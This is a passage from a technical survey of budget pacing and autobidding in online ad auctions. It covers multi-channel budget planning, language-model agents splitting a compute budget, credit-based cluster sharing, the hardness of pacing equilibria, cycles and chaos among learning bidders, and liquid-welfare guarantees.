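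In a two-week test on 1% of Meituan's traffic, the system brought at least 8.3% more clicks than the alternatives across four channels. The return on advertising spending was 8.65% higher and the cost per click 8.83% lower. In tests on logged data, the system with the shared value function got 9.35% more clicks than Meituan's existing method and a 9.8% higher return. When each agent instead trained on its own results, the system got 9.54% more clicks than the existing method, but the return was 7.34% lower because the agents paid too much for clicks.

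A test on 1% of traffic cannot show what happens when every advertiser uses such a system. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), describing *HiBid*, an earlier system for the same platform, warn that advertisers may all move their money into the best channels and drive up prices there. HiBid's planner therefore penalizes putting too much money into any one channel and keeps each channel's revenue close to its expected level. The platform is then coordinating the budgets of rival advertisers rather than dividing one advertiser's budget.

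Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AHBid*, describe a newer system from the phone maker OPPO. For each stage of the day, its planner gives each channel a budget and a target cost per click, and a controller bids to meet them. *AHBid* reports a 13.57% higher overall return than existing methods, though the platform and the baselines differ from Meituan's. Yang and colleagues also argue that separate cost targets for each channel improve results, whereas Deng and colleagues prove that such targets are redundant once the budgets are right. The two findings are probably compatible, because a planner's budgets are never exactly right and a cost target limits the waste when a channel's budget is too large.

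### How language models spend a shared budget

Language-model agents face the same problem when several tasks draw on one allowance of computation. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit. It counted tokens (the word fragments a model writes) in one setting and actions with tools in the other.

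The researchers also ran every problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels, and used the results to work out how the model could have divided the contest budget to get the most correct answers. Six leading models of mid-2026 fell short of this best division in 71 of 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and subject, and matched it in the other. Without tools, the average shortfall was 1.16 correct answers per contest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, solved 2.34 math problems per contest on the tight budget, while the best division would have yielded 3.94.

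Part of this gap comes from hindsight, because the best division relies on success rates that the model could not have known in advance. With only five runs per level, it also benefits from lucky runs. An equal split, which needs no such knowledge, beat the models' own choices on the looser budget without tools for three of the six models according to the abstract, and for four according to the results section. This comparison somewhat favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any separate attempt succeeded within a sixth of the budget. On the tight budget, equal shares can be too small to be useful, as with GPT-5.5, which would have had 38 tokens for each math problem.

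The models largely spent their budgets on a first-come, first-served basis. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budget levels, even though the order was random. On the tight budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, compared with 16.7% in an even split. With tools, the researchers examined problems that a model missed but that the best division of the budget would have covered. On the tight budget, four of the six models most often missed these problems because they had spent the budget on others. On the looser budget, four models most often missed them because they stopped after partial progress.

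Requiring agents to try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them helped in some subjects. Three of the models followed this rule while working with tools on the tight budget. All three solved more programming problems, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro rising from 2.60 to 4.10 per contest. Results in the other subjects were mixed, and the abstract-reasoning score of Tencent's Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers think this is because an agent can learn from running code where more effort will help, but often can't learn this from a brief attempt at a math problem.

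### Sharing a machine through credits

When several labs share a computing cluster, the operator cannot see whose job is most urgent. If it asks the labs to rate their jobs from 1 to 10, every lab has a reason to answer 10. Bidding with credits that have no outside value gives labs a reason not to exaggerate, because a credit spent today is not available tomorrow.

Each lab has a fair share α, the fraction of rounds it is entitled to, and starts with αT credits for T rounds. In the basic version, the labs bid credits in a first-price auction each round. With four equal labs and 1,000 rounds, each lab gets 250 credits. Its ideal utility is the value it would get from the machine in its best 250 rounds.

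No mechanism can guarantee every lab its full ideal utility. Suppose each of the four labs has a useful job in a quarter of the rounds, at random. In about 32% of the rounds, none of them has one, so even a planner who knew everything could give the labs only 68% of their ideal utility on average. As the number of labs grows, this limit falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

A lab can secure half of its ideal utility even if all the others conspire against it. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, summarize a simple argument for this from earlier work. Suppose the auction has a minimum price of 2 credits per round. The other three labs together have 750 credits, so they can win at most 375 of the 1,000 rounds. They don't know which rounds matter most to the first lab, so on average they leave at least 156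 of its best 250 rounds for it to win. Its own 250 credits can buy 125 of those, which is half of its best 250.

If a lab always bids the same amount, its rivals can learn exactly how much to bid to beat it. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, raised the guarantee to 2 − √2, about 59%, by making the bid unpredictable. When a round is among the quarter of rounds most valuable to the lab, the lab bids a random amount between 0 and about 2.41 credits. They also proved that, in this auction, no strategy that ignores the remaining budget can guarantee more than 60%.

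To go further, Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, changed the auction. Labs no longer choose an amount. Each one either requests the machine or doesn't, and the mechanism picks a winner at random from those that do. If k labs request it, the winner pays

(8/3) · k/(k+1)

credits. A lab that is alone in asking pays 1.33 credits, one of two pays 1.78, and the price approaches 2.67 as more labs compete. A lab that makes a request whenever the round is in its most valuable fraction α secures 62.5% of its ideal utility, up to an error that vanishes over many rounds. If it runs out of credits, it has paid at most 1.6 credits per win on average, so it has won at least 62.5% of αT rounds. If it has credits left, its rivals' limited credits kept them from blocking more than 37.5% of its requests.

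If all labs follow this strategy, they end up with unspent credits, and each has a reason to ask more often. For labs with equal shares, raising prices by about 2% removes that incentive. Each lab then gets at least 63% of its ideal utility when everyone follows the strategy, and about 61% if the other labs conspire.

Many jobs can wait, which makes better results possible. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) models labs whose unserved jobs stay in a queue but may expire. Each of n labs reports how many of its waiting jobs are among the most valuable 1/n of all its jobs, and the mechanism picks at random among the labs that report any. Instead of taking bids, the mechanism simulates how much each report reduces every other lab's expected service and keeps a running account for each pair of labs.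 A lab that runs up too large a debt to another must sit out for a while.

Honest labs secure the largest fraction that a fully informed planner could guarantee everyone, minus a loss that becomes negligible over many rounds. This fraction approaches 100% when jobs remain useful for a long time. Earlier work by Csóka had already reached the 63% limit for jobs that cannot wait.

All of these guarantees assume that a lab's needs in one round are independent of its needs in other rounds and of the other labs' needs. A shared conference deadline breaks that assumption, since every lab then wants the machine in the same week.

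An operator can also divide a resource without bids or simulations. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) start from a rule that helps the worst-off user as much as possible in each round separately. Users have no reason to misstate their needs under this rule, but the total amounts they receive can differ widely even when their average needs are the same. Giving priority to users who lent resources earlier corrects this. Zahedi and Freeman prove that a rule that treats users alike can combine such priority with either truthful reporting or full efficiency, but not both.

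### Regular turns

The proportional controller described earlier gives a stronger guarantee to users who value every win equally, such as a lab with an endless backlog of similar jobs or an advertiser who wants its brand seen all day. Fikioris and colleagues prove that a bidder with a fraction ρ of all the money wins at least ρT − 3√T of T rounds, no matter how its rivals bid within their own budgets. For example, a bidder with a quarter of the money wins at least 2,200 of 10,000 rounds.

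If all bidders use the controller in first-price auctions, their wins are also spread evenly over time. If the budgets add up to one credit per round, bids settle near one credit. Each winner pays about that much and lowers its next bid, while the losers' bids rise gradually until another bidder wins. When budgets are equal, the bidders eventually win in strict rotation. For four bidders and 10,000 rounds, the rotation provably starts by about round 3,700.

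When budgets are unequal, each bidder's wins over an interval of order √T rounds stay within a constant of its proportional share after the start-up period. The constant in the proof is large. If the bidder with the smallest budget has a tenth of the total, the bound allows a shortfall of 180 wins and so does not guarantee the bidder any wins in an interval shorter than 1,800 rounds. Actual play may be much more regular than the bound requires.

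### Equal endowments for people's AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes using credits on a larger scale. Every user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and each user's AI agent would bid with it for shared resources such as computing power, data, specialized tools or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone starts with equal purchasing power. The result passes his fairness test if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

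If all agents have the same budget and face the same fixed prices, the outcome always passes this test, since anyone who preferred another agent's purchases could have bought them. Repeated auctions don't guarantee this, because one agent may pay three credits for something that another gets for one.

The proposal is untested, and Tomašev and colleagues discuss several difficulties. More capable agents may bid better or get more out of the same resources, so equal currency doesn't make the users equal. They cite early evidence that stronger AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Simple yes-or-no requests, as in the cluster mechanism above, would leave less room for clever bidding, but an agent would still have to judge which requests matter most to its user. People who don't have or don't want an agent would need another way to have their preferences counted. Computing power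 is very unevenly distributed, which makes it hard to decide who should share a market.

The currency would also need a link to ordinary money, because agents will deal with businesses outside the system. If users can buy more of the currency, those with more money can add to their endowment, and users no longer start equal. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want rules and some human oversight for such exchanges.

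## Predicting whether competing agents settle down

The guarantees for a single agent take rival bids as given. When the rivals also adjust their multipliers, every change alters the prices that others pay, and they adjust in turn. Whether the multipliers settle down depends on the auction format, the number of bidders and who competes with whom.

### The pacing game

*Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Liu, 2026) sets out the standard model. Bidders with budgets compete for several goods at once, and the goods can represent the mix of slots on sale in a typical hour. Each bidder picks one multiplier λ between 0 and 1 and bids λ times its value for each good. Each good sells in a second-price auction, and tied bidders may share it. The multipliers form a pacing equilibrium if no bidder exceeds its budget and every bidder that spends less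 than its budget uses a multiplier of 1. The model takes budgets as given, although owners may choose them strategically.

Suppose slot 1 is worth 10 to bidder A and 6 to bidder B, slot 2 is worth 6 to A and 10 to B, and each has a budget of 2.4. We can find an equilibrium by guessing who wins each slot and solving for the multipliers. If each wins its favorite slot, A pays B's bid of 6λ_B and B pays A's bid of 6λ_A. Both payments must equal 2.4, so both multipliers are 0.4.

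They might instead tie on slot 2, which requires 6λ_A = 10λ_B. A pays 6λ_B for slot 1, and A and B together pay 10λ_B for slot 2. Their total spending of 16λ_B must equal their combined budgets of 4.8, so λ_B = 0.3 and λ_A = 0.5. The price of slot 2 is then 3, and B's budget buys four fifths of it. A tie on slot 1 gives the mirror image.

| Format and equilibrium | λ_A | λ_B | Value A wins | Value B wins |
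|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, even | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Second-price, A ahead | 0.5 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 8 |
| Second-price, B ahead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8 | 11.2 |
| First-price | 0.24 | 0.24 | 10 | 10 |

Both bidders spend exactly 2.4 in every row. The even second-price equilibrium is unstable. If A's multiplier rises slightly above 0.4, B pays more than 2.4 and the proportional controller lowers B's multiplier. A then pays less and raises its own multiplier further, until the market reaches the row where A is ahead. Two owners with equal budgets and mirror-image values end up with 11.2 and 8 because of a small early difference.

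In a first-price auction, a higher multiplier can take slots from a rival, but it can't raise the price of the slots the rival keeps. In a second-price auction it can do both, so the rival's spending may rise or fall. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) states that first-price pacing equilibria always exist, are essentially unique and can be computed efficiently. Second-price equilibria also always exist, but there may be several, as here.

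A pacing equilibrium balances budgets, but a bidder may still gain by changing its multiplier. If A and B had ample budgets, both would bid full value in the first-price pacing equilibrium and gain nothing. If they instead chose multipliers to maximize their gain, no pair of multipliers would be stable. As long as each wins its favorite slot, each lowers its bids until the other gains by taking both slots. The bidder that loses both can then win its favorite back by bidding slightly more. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that such a game can lack even an approximate equilibrium in fixed multipliers, and that deciding whether it has one is NP-complete.

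### Why an equilibrium can be hard to find

Finding a second-price pacing equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists, but the proof that it exists gives no quick way to find it. One example is a huge network of one-way paths that never branch or merge, where the task is to start at the beginning of one path and find an end of any path. The first path must end somewhere, but it may be exponentially long, and no known shortcut works for every network. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

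The hardness proofs build logic circuits out of bidders. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) does this for value maximizers with return-on-spend constraints. Each bidder's multiplier acts as a signal. It must fall when the bidders that set its prices have high multipliers and rises when theirs are low, so the bidder works as a gate that inverts its input. Gates wired in loops have at least one consistent state, and every equilibrium of the market encodes such a state, but finding one can be as hard as any problem in PPAD.

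For bidders with budgets, the first such result came from *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021), which ruled out fast methods only for approximations that become more exact as the market grows. *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2025) extended this to any fixed error below one third, where the error is the share of its budget that a bidder may leave unspent while still bidding below value. Liu extended it to any error below 1, so the problem remains hard even when that share is 99%.

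An exact equilibrium can also be out of reach because, with return targets, the equilibrium multipliers may be irrational numbers. In *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria*, Huang, Liu and Yan (2026) place the problem of finding an exact equilibrium in the class FIXP, which covers finding exact solutions to general systems of algebraic equations that are guaranteed to have one. They prove the same for generalized second-price auctions with either budgets or return targets.

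A platform might also want to steer agents toward the best of several equilibria. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* reports that finding the equilibrium with the highest revenue or welfare is NP-hard for second-price auctions with budgets. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) shows that even coming close to the best welfare can be hard.

These are all worst-case results, and small markets are easier. *Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Few Goods* (2026) gives an efficient method for a fixed number of goods. Another efficient method, by three of the same four researchers, works for a fixed number of bidders. In practice, "goods" means distinct combinations of values, so neither method helps in a market with many kinds of slots and many advertisers.

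### What hardness means for agents that learn

Finding a pacing equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD. If agents with modest computing needs always reached one in a reasonable number of rounds, simulating them would be an efficient way to find it, and every PPAD problem would be easy. Unless that is true, such agents must sometimes fail to settle or take impractically long.

In ordinary games without budgets, learning algorithms can give every player vanishing average regret even if their play never settles. For second-price auctions with budgets or return targets, however, *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) proves that, under the same assumption about PPAD, no efficient procedure for setting the multipliers can guarantee that all bidders respect their limits and have vanishing average regret. In some markets, at least one bidder's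 regret or overspending grows essentially in proportion to the number of auctions T. This holds even if the platform sets all the multipliers centrally and every round draws its values from the same distribution.

The result applies when the number of auctions grows polynomially with the number of bidders. With exponentially many auctions, the bidders could search for an equilibrium by brute force. No-regret bidders still approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but the result means that once bidders have budgets, there may be no efficient way for everyone in a market to be no-regret at once.

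The proof rests on an inequality that is useful in its own right. Let μₜ be an agent's price of money in round t, so that its multiplier is 1/(1+μₜ), and let μ̄ be the average of μₜ. Then

regret ≥ (σ/2) · Σ (μₜ − μ̄)² + μ* · (unspent budget) − Δ

Here μ* is the best fixed price of money in hindsight, and Δ is at most the value of one item. The constant σ is positive when the agent's best achievable gain changes smoothly with its spending. If μₜ alternates between 0.5 and 1.5, the first term adds σ/8 per round, however well the agent meets its budget. For every agent to have low regret, the multipliers must therefore stay nearly constant and agents must leave little money needlessly unspent. Together, these conditions amount to an approximate pacing equilibrium, so an efficient way to give every agent low regret would also be an efficient way to find such an equilibrium.

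A single agent's regret of order √T in a stable market is consistent with this, because rivals that are also learning make the market unstable. The outcome can still be tolerable, since liquid welfare has guarantees that don't depend on convergence.

### Conditions for convergence

The most reassuring result is for first-price auctions, where Borgs and co-authors showed in 2007 that a simple spending-based controller converges efficiently to an approximate equilibrium if it adds small random changes to the values to smooth out ties. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) extends the proof to a broader family of mechanisms. One condition is that payments rise fast enough when all bids scale up together.

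*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) proves that when value maximizers with return targets compete in first-price auctions, every multiplier converges to 1 in any market. The proof takes a limit in which each item is a tiny part of the total and time runs continuously, and it scales values so that each bidder's target is 1. Because each agent applies one multiplier to all slots, this stability can leave its owner somewhat worse off.

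The known conditions for convergence are narrower in second-price auctions. Balseiro and Gur proved that adaptive pacing converges for utility maximizers with independent values, but only under a strong condition linking all the bidders' spending. Yang and colleagues note that this condition can fail in many markets. Liu and Shen (2023) gave conditions under which value maximizers reach equilibrium if they take turns making their best response. According to Liu, recent work by Chen, Morgenstern and Yang also obtains convergence when values are widely spread rather than clustered at a few points.

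Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two value maximizers converge in the smooth limit, for any number of items, as long as their multipliers stay bounded. The state of the market is a point in a plane. When a bidder's multiplier is above 1, raising it always reduces that bidder's slack, which is the value won minus the money spent, so any patch of starting points shrinks over time. A repeating cycle would enclose a patch whose area never changed, so there can be no cycle. The argument doesn't carry over to three bidders, because paths in three dimensions can circle without enclosing anything.

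### Three bidders chasing one another

Paes Leme and colleagues built a market in which three value maximizers never settle. The values are as follows.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each slot normally goes to the bidder that values it at 2, at a price set by the bidder that values it at 1. Every agent raises its multiplier in proportion to its slack and lowers it when the slack is negative. Bidder 1's slack is 2 − λ₃, because it wins slot 1 and pays bidder 3's bid. If all three multipliers were 2, none of them would change.

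If λ₁ rises a little, bidder 2 pays more for slot 2, so λ₂ falls. Bidder 3 then pays less for slot 3, so λ₃ rises. This makes slot 1 more expensive and pushes λ₁ back down, which starts the same chain in the opposite direction. Small disturbances grow until slots begin to change hands, and the market ends up in a steady cycle. The simulations used narrow ranges instead of fixed values to avoid ties, and all three plotted runs, which started from random points, converged to the cycle.

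Each link in the ring reverses the direction of a change, so the number of bidders matters. A ring of five also cycles. In a ring of four, a rise travels around the ring and leads to a further rise, so the market settles into one of two states in which bidders alternate between high and low around the ring. The earlier example with A and B behaves like a ring of two.

The researchers linked three rings of three to get more complicated motion. The nine multipliers then moved quasiperiodically, combining two rhythms whose periods have an irrational ratio, so the pattern never repeated exactly. The motion was still orderly, and an observer could forecast it well.

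Those bidders had return targets and no budgets, but Yang and colleagues found the same cycle in simulations of budget-limited utility maximizers with nearly the same values. It appeared with both the proportional controller and the μ rule that adaptive pacing uses. With the μ rule, each bidder's regret grew in proportion to T even when the step size was proportional to 1/√T, which works well against a stable market. Choosing each agent's step size carefully therefore does not protect against a cycle caused by the agents' interaction.

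Changing the payment rule can sometimes make the multipliers settle. In a market of two linked rings, Paes Leme and colleagues had the winner pay a mixture of its own bid and the second-highest bid. The multipliers settled when the second-highest bid made up less than about 85% of the price and kept moving when it made up more. That threshold is specific to this market, but the result suggests that a small first-price component can sometimes be enough.

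### From cycles to chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially, so long-range forecasts fail even without randomness. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* shows that value maximizers with return targets can behave this way. It does so by reproducing Chua's circuit, a small electronic circuit known for voltages and currents that never settle or repeat.

The construction had to overcome the fact that bidders mostly push one another down. A higher multiplier raises a rival's prices and lowers its slack, whereas the circuit also needs variables that push one another up. The solution is an extra bidder whose multiplier stays close to 3 − λ, where λ is the multiplier of the bidder it mirrors. The extra bidder always wins one item at a price proportional to λ. It can also buy from a long list of items with reserve prices, or minimum prices, at which it makes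 a loss. If λ̄ is its own multiplier and c a large constant, the reserve prices make its slack equal to

c · (3 − λ − λ̄)

Its multiplier therefore moves quickly toward 3 − λ, the mirror image of λ. Pushing down through this mirror image has the same effect as pushing up directly. More items, with reserve prices chosen for the purpose, reproduce the circuit's one nonlinear component.

The researchers proved that markets of this kind can approximate the circuit's equations, and those of many other systems, as closely as desired. In a simulation of the resulting market, the gap between two nearby paths grew exponentially at a rate of about 0.142 per unit of time, or tenfold every 16 units. The chaos depends on a market designed to reproduce the circuit, including its reserve prices. It doesn't require anyone to bid foolishly low, since the multipliers of the bidders that represent the circuit's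 variables stay between 1.1 and 1.9.

Chaos can also arise in a very simple market if agents adjust in large jumps. Two value maximizers each value their favorite slot at 2 and the other slot at 1. They start with the same multiplier λ, and therefore always share it. Each wins its favorite slot and pays λ, so its slack is 2 − λ. With step size η, the update is

λ(t+1) = λ(t) · exp(η(2 − λ(t)))

| Round | η = 0.5, start 1.50 | η = 1.5, start 1.50 | η = 1.5, start 1.51 |
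|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 3.18 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 4.83 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| 13 | 2.00 | 2.64 | 4.09 |
| 14 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.18 |

With the small step, the multiplier settles at 2 almost at once. With the large one, it keeps overshooting, and two paths that start 0.01 apart have little in common after 13 rounds. The equilibrium is stable for η below 1. At η ≈ 1.10, the multiplier can alternate between 1 and 3. The researchers prove that chaos occurs from η ≈ 1.61, although their plots already show irregular motion at 1.5.

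The volatility doesn't change the averages in this market. Each update adds η(2 − λ) to the logarithm of the multiplier, so if the multiplier neither grows without bound nor shrinks to zero, the average price must be 2, as in equilibrium. But in another example, a single agent facing fixed reserve prices became chaotic, and both the value it won and the revenue fell well below their equilibrium levels.

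A builder can easily avoid the chaos caused by large steps. A step of 1.5 is about a hundred times the recommended 1/√T for T = 5,000 auctions. However, an agent that adds up its slack over 100 auctions before each update is in effect using a step 100 times its nominal size. Keeping multipliers at 1 or above, as a sensible value maximizer would, also removes the chaos from the two-bidder example and leaves a two-round cycle.

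None of the chaos results covers agents with budgets. The only evidence on those agents is the hardness theorems, which don't describe how the agents behave over time, and the simulated three-bidder cycle. These papers also don't measure how often real markets contain such rings.

### Telling drift from cycling

Spending reports won't show that an agent is cycling. The identity for the proportional controller implies that an agent whose multiplier swings widely and returns to where it began has spent exactly its budget. A cycling agent also meets its return target on average, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

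The multipliers themselves are more informative. Yang and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor the variance of the multipliers because, by the inequality above, high variance implies high regret when gains change smoothly with spending. A platform that runs the agents already has their multipliers, but an outside owner can see only those of its own agent.

Variance alone doesn't distinguish a cycle from drift, in which demand changes and the agents rightly follow. Three further checks can help:

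- **Plot one agent's multiplier against another's.** Drift traces a wandering line, but a cycle traces a loop and passes through the same points in the same order. In the three-bidder market, the agents also peak in a fixed sequence. Daily demand produces loops too, so the operator should first remove the usual daily pattern.
- **Freeze all the multipliers for a short time.** If spending per auction keeps moving, the cause lies outside the agents. If it levels off, the agents were driving one another.
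- **Halve every agent's step size.** Overshooting of the kind in the table shrinks or disappears. A ring of competitors keeps cycling, only more slowly, and the operator then has to change the payment rule or the way the agents interact.

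## Bounding the value that competing agents lose

Agents that learn against one another may never converge, but the liquid welfare they can lose is limited. In several common auction formats, they achieve at least about half the liquid welfare of the best allocation. Pacing agents can lose the other half even in a very simple market.

### A market that loses half

A jeweler and a poster shop each have $100 to spend on the same 10,000 ad slots. A slot is worth $1 to the jeweler and 1 cent to the poster shop. The slots sell one after another in second-price auctions, and both agents follow the μ rule, under which they start by bidding their full value.

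The jeweler wins the first slot and pays the poster shop's bid of 1 cent. This payment equals the jeweler's budget rate, so its μ stays at zero. The poster shop pays nothing, so its μ stays at zero too. The same thing happens in every later round, so the jeweler wins every slot and spends its whole budget.

Those slots are worth $10,000 to the jeweler, but liquid welfare caps its contribution at its budget of $100. The poster shop contributes nothing. If the jeweler had received only 100 slots, it would still have contributed $100, and the other 9,900 would have been worth $99 to the poster shop. Liquid welfare is therefore $100 out of a possible $199.

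The example adapts one that Fikioris and Tardos (2023) give for first-price auctions in *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions*. In their version, the jeweler bids 1 cent and the poster shop bids very slightly less. The jeweler again wins everything and spends its whole budget. Neither has much reason to change, because the jeweler could save at most $1 in total by bidding lower, and the poster shop would have to pay at least full value for any slot it won. If the poster shop's value per slot is even smaller, and both budgets shrink to match, the loss gets even closer to half.

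### Half the optimum without an equilibrium

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that the worst possible loss at an equilibrium of a truthful auction is half the value when bidders maximize value subject to return targets. Babaioff and co-authors proved the same bound for other objectives in 2021. Both results assume that the bidders have reached a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder plays a fixed strategy, but learning agents may never reach one.

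Gaitonde and colleagues proved the same bound for the learning process itself. If every bidder runs the μ rule, expected liquid welfare over T rounds satisfies

LW ≥ OPT/2 − error

where OPT is the best expected liquid welfare that any allocation could achieve. The multipliers may cycle or drift forever. Bidders may use different step sizes, and their values in a given round may be correlated. But each round's values must come from the same distribution, independently of earlier rounds.

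With n bidders and values of at most v̄, the error is of order n·v̄·√(T·log(n·v̄·T)). The guarantee is weak over a short horizon because this error can be large relative to OPT/2. For ten bidders with values up to 1, the error is about 3,400 after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, while OPT/2 is at most 5,000. After a million rounds, the error is about 40,000 and OPT/2 is at most 500,000.

The result holds for "core auctions", in which no group of bidders could make a side deal with the seller that would leave all of them better off, judging by their bids. First-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions are all core auctions.

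The proof starts with the bidders who won slots worth at least their budgets. Each contributes its whole budget to liquid welfare, which is the most it could contribute under any allocation.

Every other bidder won less value than its budget, and because it never bids above its value, it never ran out of money. In some rounds its μ was above zero and it bid below its value. Each stretch of such rounds starts and ends with μ at zero. Since μ moves in proportion to the gap between spending and ρ, spending over the stretch must average about ρ per round. The bidder won at least as much value as it spent. In the best allocation, it needs no more than ρ of value per round on average, because value beyond its budget would not count. So in these rounds the bidder wins at least about as much value as it needs in the best allocation.

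In the remaining rounds, μ is zero and the bidder bids its full value. Suppose the best allocation would give the bidder a slot that it values at 8. Either the bidder wins that slot, or another bidder pays at least 8 for it, because the winner never pays less than the highest losing bid. So if the bidder loses value in these rounds, the seller receives at least that much in payment.

Liquid welfare can therefore fall short of the optimum by no more than the seller's total revenue R, apart from the error:

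LW ≥ OPT − R − error

Revenue never exceeds liquid welfare, so substituting LW for R gives the bound of one half.

Independence between rounds matters because a bidder might bid its full value in exactly those rounds in which the best allocation would have given it unusually valuable slots. Since the agent sets μ before it sees the round's values, independence makes such coincidences largely cancel out over many rounds, and the error term covers what remains.

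The inequality with R can also give a tighter bound for a particular market. In the jeweler's market, revenue and liquid welfare are both $100, so the optimum is at most $200, and it is actually $199. Where agents pay only 60% of the liquid welfare they generate, the optimum is at most 1.6 times that welfare, so they have lost at most 37.5% of the optimum. A platform that runs the agents and trusts their value estimates can calculate this bound from its records, provided there are enough rounds to make the error small.

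The proof still holds if an agent bids anything up to its value while μ is above zero, as long as it updates μ in the usual way. Gaitonde and colleagues also extend the result to three related gradient methods, and different bidders may use different methods. The guaranteed share is then slightly below one half and approaches it as the step size shrinks relative to ρ. Lucier and colleagues obtain the same factor of 2 for single-slot auctions when bidders have return targets as well as budgets and all run the algorithm from that paper.

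### Regret and welfare in the Bing simulations

In the simulations on Bing data, Gaitonde and colleagues measured liquid welfare as well as regret. They compared the μ rule with optimistic gradient descent, Adam and the older fixed-percentage rule described earlier. Optimistic gradient descent adjusts each update by the change since the previous one. Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, sets its effective step size from past updates. Campaigns with fewer than 1,000 auctions kept their original bids, and each auction had only one winner.

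| Rule | Regret exponent, second-price | Liquid welfare, second-price | Regret exponent, first-price | Liquid welfare, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ rule | 0.573 | 22.84 | 0.540 | 23.42 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 0.574 | 22.84 | 0.538 | 23.41 |
| Adam | 0.565 | 22.65 | 0.547 | 23.15 |
| Fixed percentage | 0.679 | 22.60 | 0.692 | 23.14 |

The exponents are powers of T, with regret measured for value maximizers. Liquid welfare is in normalized units.

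In second-price auctions, Adam's regret grew slightly more slowly than the μ rule's, but liquid welfare was 0.8% lower. This is only thin evidence of a trade-off between what is good for each agent and what is good for the market. In first-price auctions, Adam did worse on both measures. Even in second-price auctions, its total regret was higher at the campaign lengths in the data, probably because it takes longer to adapt. Its total regret would be lower only in longer campaigns, so most advertisers in this sample would have had no reason to switch to it.

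The fixed-percentage rule, whose regret grew fastest, also had the lowest liquid welfare in both formats, but only about 1% below the best rule. These figures compare the rules only with one another, so they don't show how far any of them fell short of the best possible allocation.

### Any method with low regret

A platform can make every bidder use the same rule only if it runs all the agents. Fikioris and Tardos study sequential first-price auctions in which bidders can use different rules and values can follow any sequence, even one that an adversary chooses. They require only that each bidder gain at least 1/γ of what the best fixed multiplier would have earned it, minus a small regret term. If all bidders are no-regret (γ = 1), the optimal liquid welfare is at most about 2.41 times the actual liquid welfare, plus a term that grows with the number of bidders and their regret.

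The proof uses what a bidder would have gained by bidding with a fixed multiplier λ. If this would have used up the bidder's budget B, the bidder would have spent about B on slots worth at least B/λ, for a gain of about (1/λ − 1)·B. If the budget would have lasted, the argument depends on the prices of the slots that the best allocation gives this bidder. The bidder could have won many of these slots at a profit if their prices were low, and high prices mean high revenue for the seller, which is again at most liquid welfare.

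A no-regret bidder gains at least about as much as it would have with any fixed multiplier. For γ = 1, the resulting bound is the larger of 1 + 1/λ and λ/(1 − λ). It is smallest at λ = 1/√2, where both expressions equal 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The jeweler's market shows that the worst case is at least 2.

The spend-or-save dilemma makes it impossible to guarantee γ = 1 when values and rival bids can be arbitrary. Fikioris and Tardos's algorithm achieves γ = T/B, which is 3.75 for the shoe shop. Adaptive pacing guarantees the same ratio in second-price auctions. If every bidder did only that well, the welfare bound would be about 4.4, which guarantees just 23% of the optimum. For large γ the bound is roughly γ + 1/2. It cannot be much better, because if the only bidder with a substantial value for the slots sits out three quarters of the auctions, γ is 4 and the market loses about three quarters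 of its value.

Agents may do much better in practice than in the worst case. An operator who knows the bidders' values can calculate their regret from the logs without knowing how they chose their bids. The Bing simulations don't show whether agents do better than this bound, because their first-price regret figures are for value maximizers and the bound applies to utility maximizers.

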